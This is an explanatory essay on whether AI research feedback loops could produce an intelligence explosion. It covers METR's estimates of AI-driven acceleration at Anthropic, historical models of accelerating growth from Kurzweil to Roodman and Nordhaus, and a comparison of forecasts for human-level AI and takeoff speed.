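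The surveys are the weakest part of the evidence. In informal polls on Slack, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers very little weight. The answers are still consistent with a twofold acceleration. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, all the work together would go about twice as fast.

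In September, Anthropic said it had not found a sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. The central estimates in METR's report are compatible with that. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than twofold. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's September document for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. METR also had several more weeks of data, from a time when new models were finishing training.

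The two organisations disagree more clearly about what Anthropic told the public over the summer. METR compared the company's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold that its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised a separate report on where the company stands against that policy. Both figures are so uncertain that whether AI's contribution is slightly above or below twofold matters more for the company's rules than for the argument about an intelligence explosion.

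### How strong the feedback loop needs to be

Progress can become twice as fast and then stay at the new speed. For an intelligence explosion, the speed has to keep rising. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI would produce self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or compute. In their model, this happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

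r × u × s > 1

- *r* is the returns to research, as in the earlier models.
- *u* is how much research effort rises, in proportional terms, when AI gains one point on Epoch's index.
- *s* is how many points AI gains when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7 (the base of natural logarithms).

They set *r* at 1 because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and compute for experiments had each been growing about threefold a year. They set *s* at 6.5, the gain in Epoch's data when developers increase training compute by the same factor, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. They found almost no direct evidence on *u*, so they calculated that it would have to be 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15 per cent more research effort for each point.

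Each time efficiency doubles, AI gains about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research as the last, so those 4.5 points have to double the research effort just to keep the pace constant. A gain of 15 per cent per point, compounded continuously, is enough to do this. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

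Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate of the actual figure. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency raises research effort by only 48 per cent, and the next doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the last.

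The fourfold figure has the usual problems of self-reports, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also comes from people using Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gap between two other models. The figure describes how much faster people work, but research also needs compute. If quadrupling labour alone only doubles research effort, the gain falls to about 4 per cent per point.

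Other weaknesses could push the answer the opposite way. The 9 per cent is an average from early 2025 onwards, and the gain per point has probably been rising, so the average probably understates the effect of the latest few points, which is what matters now. Anthropic's staff claimed that their productivity doubled, from about sixfold to twelvefold, between Mythos 5 and the best internal model of October. If that model scored less than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5, their answers would put the recent gain above the threshold. But these answers come from the Slack polls that METR distrusted, and they measure individual productivity rather than the company's total research effort, so they can't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. They do show that the answer depends heavily on the period and the measure.

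The threshold itself depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues used a threefold annual gain, but list other estimates. If research inputs grow threefold a year in every case, the thresholds are:

| Annual gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research (*r*) | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
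| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

Under the last estimate, which covers all parts of AI development, a gain of 9 per cent per point would already be enough. The inputs may also have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had risen a hundredfold in six months. Counting this as research effort would lower *r* and raise the threshold. The calculation shows what companies would need to measure, but the figures are too uncertain to rule out self-sustaining acceleration.

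A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still make progress much faster. With the central figures (a fourfold gain over 16 points, and a threshold of 15 per cent), each 1 per cent gain in efficiency from outside inputs leads to a further gain of about 0.56 per cent, then another 0.32 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 per cent. A laboratory that keeps adding people and chips would eventually progress faster than it would without the loop, but the acceleration would end. METR's finding of a twofold increase in one year is compatible with this. Reviewers would have to check whether the pace keeps rising after accounting for growth in staff and compute to distinguish such a loop from a self-sustaining one.

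METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more evidence arrived. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more sceptical. In Smith's summary, they accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last. They also estimate a model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

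On Epoch's index, each additional point requires multiplying compute by the same factor, so the compute needed per point should rise even if research is going well. That makes the rise weaker evidence than it seems that ideas are getting harder to find. If they are, a strong feedback loop is less likely, but how much less depends on how much harder they get.

### Progress on tasks that are easy to check

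The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to follow mathematics, where AI went from unreliable arithmetic to solving famous open problems in about three years. In the passage Smith quotes, he argues that AI becomes superhuman wherever it can check its answers and practise thousands of times, and that it can do both in AI research. He estimates that each automated researcher could do about 50 times as much work a week as a person, because today's systems work about ten times as fast and can run through nights and weekends.

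Some AI research fits this description, such as writing code that makes a chip multiply numbers faster. But testing a new network design may require a large training run, and working 50 times as fast doesn't make that run finish sooner.

Cunningham and colleagues show how uneven progress of this kind can temporarily speed up growth. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If it makes that process a hundred times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency nearly doubles. Further improvements to the same process could save at most another half a unit. Some processes also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, for example, can become at most twice as efficient.

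They also distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad capabilities useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could become much better at programming, mathematics and improving its own training while advancing slowly at work where success is hard to define or data are scarce. A narrow acceleration might still spread, for example if AI discovered a way for models to learn new tasks from very few examples. Because Anthropic's index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, METR's twofold figure could reflect a narrow acceleration, with much less improvement elsewhere.

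## Does history show growth heading towards a singularity?

The case for an intelligence explosion depends on AI systems that do AI research. An older argument for a singularity relies instead on the claim that growth in technology, population and the world economy has been speeding up for thousands of years, and that extending the curves leads to a singularity within decades. In one version, published in 1960, the singularity falls on 13 November 2026.

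### Kurzweil's law and his milestones

Ray Kurzweil set out his "law of accelerating returns" in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and in a 2001 essay. He argued that evolution and technology both use the products of one stage to build the next, so each stage takes less time. For example, engineers use computers to design better computers. He wrote that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. If the rate doubles every ten years, the total is close to that, at 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

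Kurzweil knew that individual technologies level off. He expected a new one to take over each time, as transistors did when engineers could no longer make vacuum tubes smaller and faster. That expectation has held up well for computing, but he applied his law of accelerating returns to technology in general, where the record is mixed. The first Moon landing and the first commercial flights of the Boeing 747 came within a year of each other, and aviation has advanced much less in the half-century since than in the half-century before.

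To show that the pattern goes back to the origin of life, he chose milestones such as the first cells, the first mammals, writing and the personal computer. He plotted how long ago each one occurred against the time until the next, using logarithmic scales for both. The points fell close to a straight line, with the gaps between milestones shrinking towards zero near the present.

Critics objected that the choice of milestones produces the line. Suppose someone lists one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from 10 million, and so on down to ten years ago. Each gap is 90 per cent of the age of the event that starts it, so the points form a straight line whatever the events are. People choose milestones in roughly this way because they know and care more about recent history. A historian who chose milestones this way in 1900 would have drawn a line that converged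 on 1900.

The date of convergence is just as sensitive. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) describes a law of acceleration for human history that François Meyer proposed in 1947, based on four upswings in 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 and 1750. Each gap between upswings is about 40 per cent as long as the one before, so the series would converge around 2180 if it continued. Without the upswing of 1100, the same method gives a date near the year 5000.

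Kurzweil answered by combining fifteen lists of milestones that other people had drawn up. This means he didn't pick the events to suit his theory, but all fifteen lists could still favour the recent past, so the resulting chart is very weak evidence. His data on the price of computing are much better, because nobody has to decide which events count.

Even if Kurzweil's law is right, growth never reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil expected double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially, as in Ord's A log A example. He thought this was happening in the chip industry, where better products attracted more investment, which paid for faster improvement.

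### An equation for world population

Three researchers in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois did find a curve that reaches infinity. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Von Foerster and his co-authors suggested that people, who can communicate and cooperate, might do the opposite, so that a larger population would be better at overcoming nature and would grow faster. The equation that best fitted their data was:

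N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

*N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that halving the time left roughly doubles the population. When *t* reaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, the denominator is zero and *N* is infinite. The equation dA/dt = kA^p produces the same kind of finite-time singularity when *p* is about 2.

They seem to have been partly joking, since they chose a Friday the 13th and concluded that our descendants would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". But their equation fitted the data well, with a typical error of about 7 per cent over nearly two thousand years, and the margin of error on the date was five and a half years. The table compares the equation with what happened next.

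| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | about 7.8 |

For three decades the world had more people than the equation predicted. The mathematician Brad Willms noted in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that this was still true in 1994, halfway to doomsday. But by then the mechanism behind the equation had been failing for a quarter of a century, although the population totals did not yet show it. The equation required average growth to rise from 1.6 per cent a year in the 1960s to 2.4 per cent in the 1980s, whereas actual growth fell from 2.0 to 1.8 per cent.

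### Why more people once meant faster growth

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained both the long acceleration and its end. His basic model has two parts:

- Everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people therefore produce twice the percentage growth in technology.
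- Better technology feeds more people instead of making them richer, because population grows until income falls back to subsistence. This is Thomas Malthus's theory of population.

Together they imply that the population growth rate is proportional to population. In Kremer's data, which run from one million BCE to 1990, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

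The figures for prehistory are rough guesses, so Kremer's second test is valuable. If the model is right, regions that had no contact with each other should have developed at different speeds, with the largest and most populous ahead. He found that they did, up to about 1500. There were only a few such regions, and large ones may have had other advantages, such as more plants and animals suitable for farming. But a historian's bias towards recent events can't explain this result.

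Kremer's fuller model also accounts for the break. Population takes time to catch up with technology, so when technology improves fast enough, income rises above subsistence. Past a certain income, people have fewer children as they get richer, so the link from output to population weakens and eventually reverses. World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved, without the famine or collapse that a Malthusian might have expected.

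### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, read the same history differently. He used estimates of world output going back two million years and proposed that the economy grows at a steady exponential rate for a long time, then switches to a much faster one. A revised version of the paper from 2000 gives these figures for the model he preferred:

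| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |
| Possible next mode | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | within a century |

The last row is based on the assumption that the next jump in speed will resemble one of the earlier ones, each of which made growth more than a hundred times faster. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year.

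Hanson's model had an average error of 1.7 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best hyperbola (the type of curve von Foerster and colleagues used), which reached infinity in 2004. But Hanson's model has more adjustable numbers, so it ought to fit better. His forecast depends on very few jumps, and one of them is from the growth of animal brains to that of human output, which aren't really the same quantity. In a later version (2000), he describes the evidence as only weakly suggesting a new mode.

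The row for industry can already be checked. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and he explained the gap between that and the table's 6.3 years by saying that the switch from farming was still under way. If the two modes contributed equally in 2020, as his model implies, output should have been doubling about every 12 or 13 years by then. Instead, it took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, so growth had slowed rather than sped up as the model implied.

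### Roodman's explosion in 2047

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the most careful attempt to fit a single accelerating curve to world output. It starts from standard economic theory. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. Investment is now four times as large and adds 4 units to each input, which takes them from 2 to 6. Output becomes 6 × 6 = 36, a ninefold increase, compared with fourfold in the first generation.

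Economists usually avoid this result by assuming that technology and population grow at fixed rates that output doesn't affect. Roodman points out that growth is steady in such models only because economists assume it. The curve therefore has some theory behind it, though the explosive version could still be wrong.

He then added random shocks, to represent events such as plagues and wars, and fitted the model to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He found that the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy to the power 0.55, so an economy ten times as large grows about three and a half times as fast. In the fitted model, the median year in which output reaches infinity is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

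This tiny probability holds only if the model is correct, and Roodman's own checks suggest it isn't quite. He repeatedly fitted the model to the data up to some date and used it to predict the next data point. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above nearly all the predictions, and every figure since 1990 has been low compared with the predictions. A smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047 with his exponent would have been growing at more than 6 per cent a year in 2019, whereas actual growth over the previous two decades averaged less than 4 per cent.

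Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, because inventions take time to spread and so growth has to happen in finite steps. He regards the infinity in his model as a sign that the economy is unstable over the long run and that steady growth may not last. The instability could also make output fall. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the simulated economy grew explosively and then collapsed. If growth does take off again, he considers AI the most plausible cause.

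### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2021) asked what an economy approaching a singularity would look like, rather than extending a curve of past growth. In his model, the number of workers stays constant while information technology keeps improving. If firms can easily replace people with computers, capital (machines, buildings and software) takes a growing share of income, and growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays the same.

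Suppose better technology makes existing capital 10 per cent more productive each year. When capital earns 30 per cent of all income, this adds about 3 per cent a year to output. When capital earns 90 per cent, it adds about 9 per cent, and the extra output pays for still more capital.

Nordhaus derived six predictions from this and compared them with economic data.

| If a singularity were approaching | What the data showed |
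|---|---|
| Productivity growth would speed up | It was slowing down |
| Wage growth would speed up | It was slowing down |
| Capital would grow faster than output | It was growing slightly more slowly |
| Capital goods would rapidly become cheaper | Outside computing, prices fell slowly |
| Capital's share of income would approach 100% | It was rising, but slowly |
| Information technology would come to dominate capital | Its share was rising, but slowly |

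In *Failed Singularity Model* on Overcoming Bias, which discusses an earlier version of the paper, Hanson noted that the data contradicted four of the six predictions. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on an effective altruism forum, the trends that do point towards a singularity are so slow that they put it no earlier than 2100.

These results are good evidence that computers were not already moving the economy towards a singularity in the 2010s. They are much weaker evidence about AI that arrives later and can suddenly do most kinds of work, because the indicators would barely change until firms had adopted it widely.

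Newer evidence on productivity also counts against acceleration. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, grows linearly rather than exponentially across countries and periods. Linear growth corresponds to *p* = 0 in the equation dA/dt = kA^p, far below the threshold of 1. Roodman's technical paper reappeared in May 2026, but it still uses data from 2019 and gives the same median year.

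### Could AI restore the broken link?

The population equation failed because more output stopped producing more people. More people still produced more ideas, and more ideas still produced more output, so the failure doesn't show that ideas ran out or that growth can never accelerate again. Tom Davidson made this point about Roodman's model in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. If ideas get harder to find, even steady growth requires a growing population, so it isn't surprising that growth hasn't sped up since about 1880. But the same theories predict faster-than-exponential growth if output can once again increase the number of workers.

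Scott Alexander's blog essay *1960* (2019) described the slowdown in population growth as a cancelled singularity and suggested that AI could revive it by turning money into researchers. He labelled the essay very speculative. But AI workers could multiply faster than human ones, because a company can start a new copy of an AI system as soon as it has the chips. The 1960 equation required population to grow by 4 per cent a year by 2002 and 14 per cent by 2020. Few countries have ever managed 4 per cent through births alone, and children take about twenty years to become workers, so population would have fallen behind the equation by the early 2000s even if families had stayed large.

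A rough calculation suggests that growth would accelerate if machines did all the work, even though ideas are getting much harder to find. Suppose the economy invests a fixed share of its output in machines and another fixed share in research. When the stock of machines doubles, cumulative research doubles too. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy imply returns to research of about 0.3, so productivity rises by 23 per cent. If machines do all the work, output then rises about 2.5-fold, so the next doubling of machines takes less time than the last. A software loop with a fixed number of chips can't add machines, so it would need returns above 1 for growth to accelerate.

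Production may also need something that doesn't increase with output, such as human labour or land. If this input always earns the same share of income, doubling the machines less than doubles output before any gain in productivity. In this simple model, growth accelerates only if the fixed input's share is smaller than the returns to research, here 30 per cent. Human labour alone earns roughly 60 per cent of income in rich countries, and its supply no longer rises with output, so the model predicts no acceleration today. AI would have to cut that share by at least half, and land and other scarce resources would further lower the limit on labour's share. The 0.3 estimate for returns to research is very uncertain, and a few tasks that only people can do might slow growth more than their share of income suggests. But capital's share of income is probably the most useful of Nordhaus's six indicators,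 since it would have to rise from about 40 per cent to more than 70 for growth to accelerate.

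## When do forecasters expect it, and how have earlier dates fared?

Good's date for an ultraintelligent machine has passed. Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029, and the period Vinge predicted ends in 2030. The newest forecasts range from next year to the end of the century, partly because forecasters are predicting different events.

### How the old dates have fared

Good claimed only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to appear in the twentieth century, so one miss is weak evidence about his judgement.

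In 1993, Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, but it had not arrived by 2023. His other estimate, a window of 2005 to 2030, is still open. He added the window because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making the same promise for thirty years, and Vinge wanted to commit to fixed dates. He gave no test for the event, however, so people may still disagree after 2030 about whether it has happened.

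Kurzweil was more specific. His test for 2029 is whether a computer can pass the Turing test (convincing human judges in conversation that it is a person), and by the singularity of 2045 he means "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability". Both dates are open, but several of his intermediate predictions have come due:

- He estimated that matching a brain takes 10¹⁶ calculations a second and expected a supercomputer to reach this by 2010. Japan's K computer did so in late 2011.
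- He expected $1,000 to buy the same power by around 2020. A $699 graphics card from that year, Nvidia's RTX 3080, managed about 3 × 10¹³ standard calculations a second, so $1,000 bought a few hundred times too little. The gap is smaller for the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks can use.
- He expected brain scanning to produce an effective model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. It hasn't, and the AI systems of the 2020s learned mostly from text.

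If human-level AI arrives by 2029, Kurzweil will have predicted the date correctly despite being largely wrong about how it would be achieved. He has also bet software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine will pass a Turing test in which judges interview each candidate for two hours. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, but their conversations lasted only five minutes.

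Bostrom (1997) argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century, so his forecast runs until about 2033.

### Do forecasters choose dates they will live to see?

Sceptics say that people who predict the singularity place it just within their own lifetimes, in time to save them from death. The computer scientist Pattie Maes once compared the dates when colleagues expected to upload their minds to computers with the years they would turn seventy, and found that the two nearly matched. The writer Kevin Kelly later named the pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

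Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the charge that forecasters predict human-level AI for around the end of their own lives in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing to* (2012). They used a collection of 257 statements about the future of AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They estimated the year each forecaster would die and subtracted it from the predicted date. If the charge were true, the differences should have clustered around zero, but they were widely spread.

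More than a third of the forecasts, whenever they were made, put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. A prediction at that distance is near enough to interest people, but far enough away that few will remember it when it fails. Experts' forecasts were similar to those of non-experts and to forecasts that had already failed.

This is a good reason not to defer to a confident individual, but it doesn't show that human-level AI will always be twenty years away, and in recent forecasts the expected wait has shrunk. AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked machine-learning researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that they gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 at the end of 2024. The expected wait fell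 from 45 years to 18 over eight years.

### The forecasts for 2027

The detailed forecasts with the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, describes a trade-off between plausibility and detail, since a vaguer story is more likely to come true. When the writers started, the scenario's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast, meaning he thought AI was about equally likely to progress faster or slower. His median had moved to 2028 before the scenario was finished, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

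The group's dates have changed a lot since. Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 by November. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for that milestone about a year and a half earlier, after coding agents improved faster than they had expected. It also gave dates for an "automated coder", meaning AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030.

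*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's August update, includes a simple method that shows how much such dates depend on their inputs. The method takes the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, subtracts 1, and assumes the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current factor at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the factor for an automated coder at 20. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. With a doubling time of three and a half months, which the group calculated from Anthropic's staff surveys, it arrives in November 2027. With the five-month doubling time but a current factor of only 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as roughly the lowest plausible value, it arrives in spring 2030.

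The group's forecasts changed sharply in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The forecast for the superhuman researcher assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so a pause in 2027 would not prove it wrong.

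The jump came mainly from METR's report on Anthropic, which they take to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then kept only the simulations that matched the November speed-up, and in those the median date for a superhuman researcher is February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May makes the date later, because AI's effect grows more slowly in the simulations that match both months than in most of those that match November alone.

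Filtering is reasonable if the model is broadly right, but a result to which the model gave such a low probability is also evidence that the model is wrong. The group accepts this and spends part of the update looking for the mistake, but reaches no firm conclusion. The group's simpler extrapolations, which don't rely on the filter, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, but they aren't independent checks because several use Anthropic's own data. At the low end of METR's range, total progress is only 1.3 times as fast. AI's 80 per cent share of that increase would be a factor of 1.24, which would have warranted a much smaller revision.

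Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, was also alarmed by METR's report and by the hundreds of mathematical results that AI had recently produced. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development continues at its current pace, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and worries that some people are overreacting. Most people in the AI safety community still expect the most extreme dangers in a few years rather than a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

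Recent experience gives some support to the short forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against the previous 18 months of progress. Of the forecasters he compared, superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

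*AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this estimate to 75 per cent. They were grading their own forecast, but against figures they had published in advance.

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these comparisons measure the wrong thing, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks. He looked instead at how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. Naam's data and METR's finding can both be right, since METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. But a company that dismissed its researchers would need AI to do the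 untidy work too, so his evidence is a strong reason to doubt the 2027 date.

### Different events, different dates

Most other forecasts are about different events. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was about a 30 per cent chance of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement by 2027, and roughly a 60 per cent chance by the end of 2028. This would not require superintelligence, because the successor might be only slightly better than the system that built it.

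In July 2026, forecasts on Metaculus, a site where anyone can submit predictions, were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Weakly general AI is a single system that passes a short list of tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The first general AI system has to pass harder tests and control a robot that assembles a model car.

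The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026 on when AGI would arrive. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) gives the institute's definition, which requires AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals in 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The experts' median was 2050, and a separate group of superforecasters said 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts considered 80 per cent likely.

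In a small pilot survey that METR ran in 2025, the median AI expert gave a 20 per cent chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent.

| Forecast | Event | Date or chance | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR pilot, 2025 | AI progress becomes three times as fast | 20% (experts) or 8% (superforecasters) by 2029 | none |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers alone are worth more than the best people without AI | Probably 2027 | No major deliberate slowdown |
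| Clark, May 2026 | AI builds its successor without people | About 60% by end of 2028 | none |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a short list of tests | August 2028 | none |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including robotics | October 2032 | none |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | Current pace continues |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | As fast as technically feasible |
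| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals in most non-physical work at limited cost | 2050 (experts) | It happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | Science continues without major disruption |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 | Science continues without major disruption |

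Much of the spread in dates arises because the forecasts are about different events, as the second column shows. Without contradicting themselves, someone could expect AI to take over AI research in 2028, pass the robotics test in 2032 and replace the last human occupation decades later.

The two AI Impacts dates are harder to reconcile. They are 56 years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the dates differ. The wording of a question can evidently change the answer by half a century, which makes 2042 look much less reliable. The survey is also old and had a response rate of only 10 per cent. It probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences where AI Impacts found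 its participants.

Different definitions don't explain all the disagreement in the table. The AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute both ask about AI that outperforms leading professionals at most desk work. The AI Futures Project gives it roughly an even chance of arriving before 2028, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts say 2050. The experts answered before METR's November report, and their definition includes a limit on cost, but neither difference seems enough to account for a gap of more than twenty years. The two groups probably disagree about the feedback loop itself.

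Some forecasts don't define what they predict. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Lee notes that the report marks its own predictions each year (two right, five partly right and three wrong in the latest round), but nobody can mark this one without first deciding what it means. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is better defined, because its chief executive had described such a system as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned that description into something people could check, and argued that such a system probably wouldn't arrive on time.

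### Takeoff speed

An arrival date for human-level AI also leaves out takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. If two people both expect human-level AI in 2030, but one expects a takeoff of six months and the other of twenty years, their dates for superintelligence are almost two decades apart. Vinge wondered what the world would be like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first superhuman machine.

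In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano proposed defining takeoff speed by the growth of world output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, far above anything in the historical record, so even a slow takeoff would feel extraordinarily fast. A takeoff is fast if output doubles within a year with no four-year doubling first.

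Christiano thought a slow takeoff more likely. He argued that before anyone builds an AI system that transforms the economy, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already be very valuable. On this view, a slow takeoff brings large effects sooner than a fast one would, because weaker systems change the economy years before superintelligence arrives.

His new forecast is hard to reconcile with that expectation. World output was still growing by a few per cent a year in 2026. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output doubled during 2028, there would almost certainly have been no four-year doubling beforehand, and the takeoff would be fast by his own definition. But the definition is based on output, and superintelligence might exist for years before there were enough factories and power stations for output to grow that quickly.

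Researchers have generally expected a longer gap between human-level and vastly superhuman machines. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of reaching the human level, and 60 per cent within thirty years. The surveys also ask how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion is to be broadly correct. The argument is that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In 2023 slightly more than half of respondents said the chance was about even or better.

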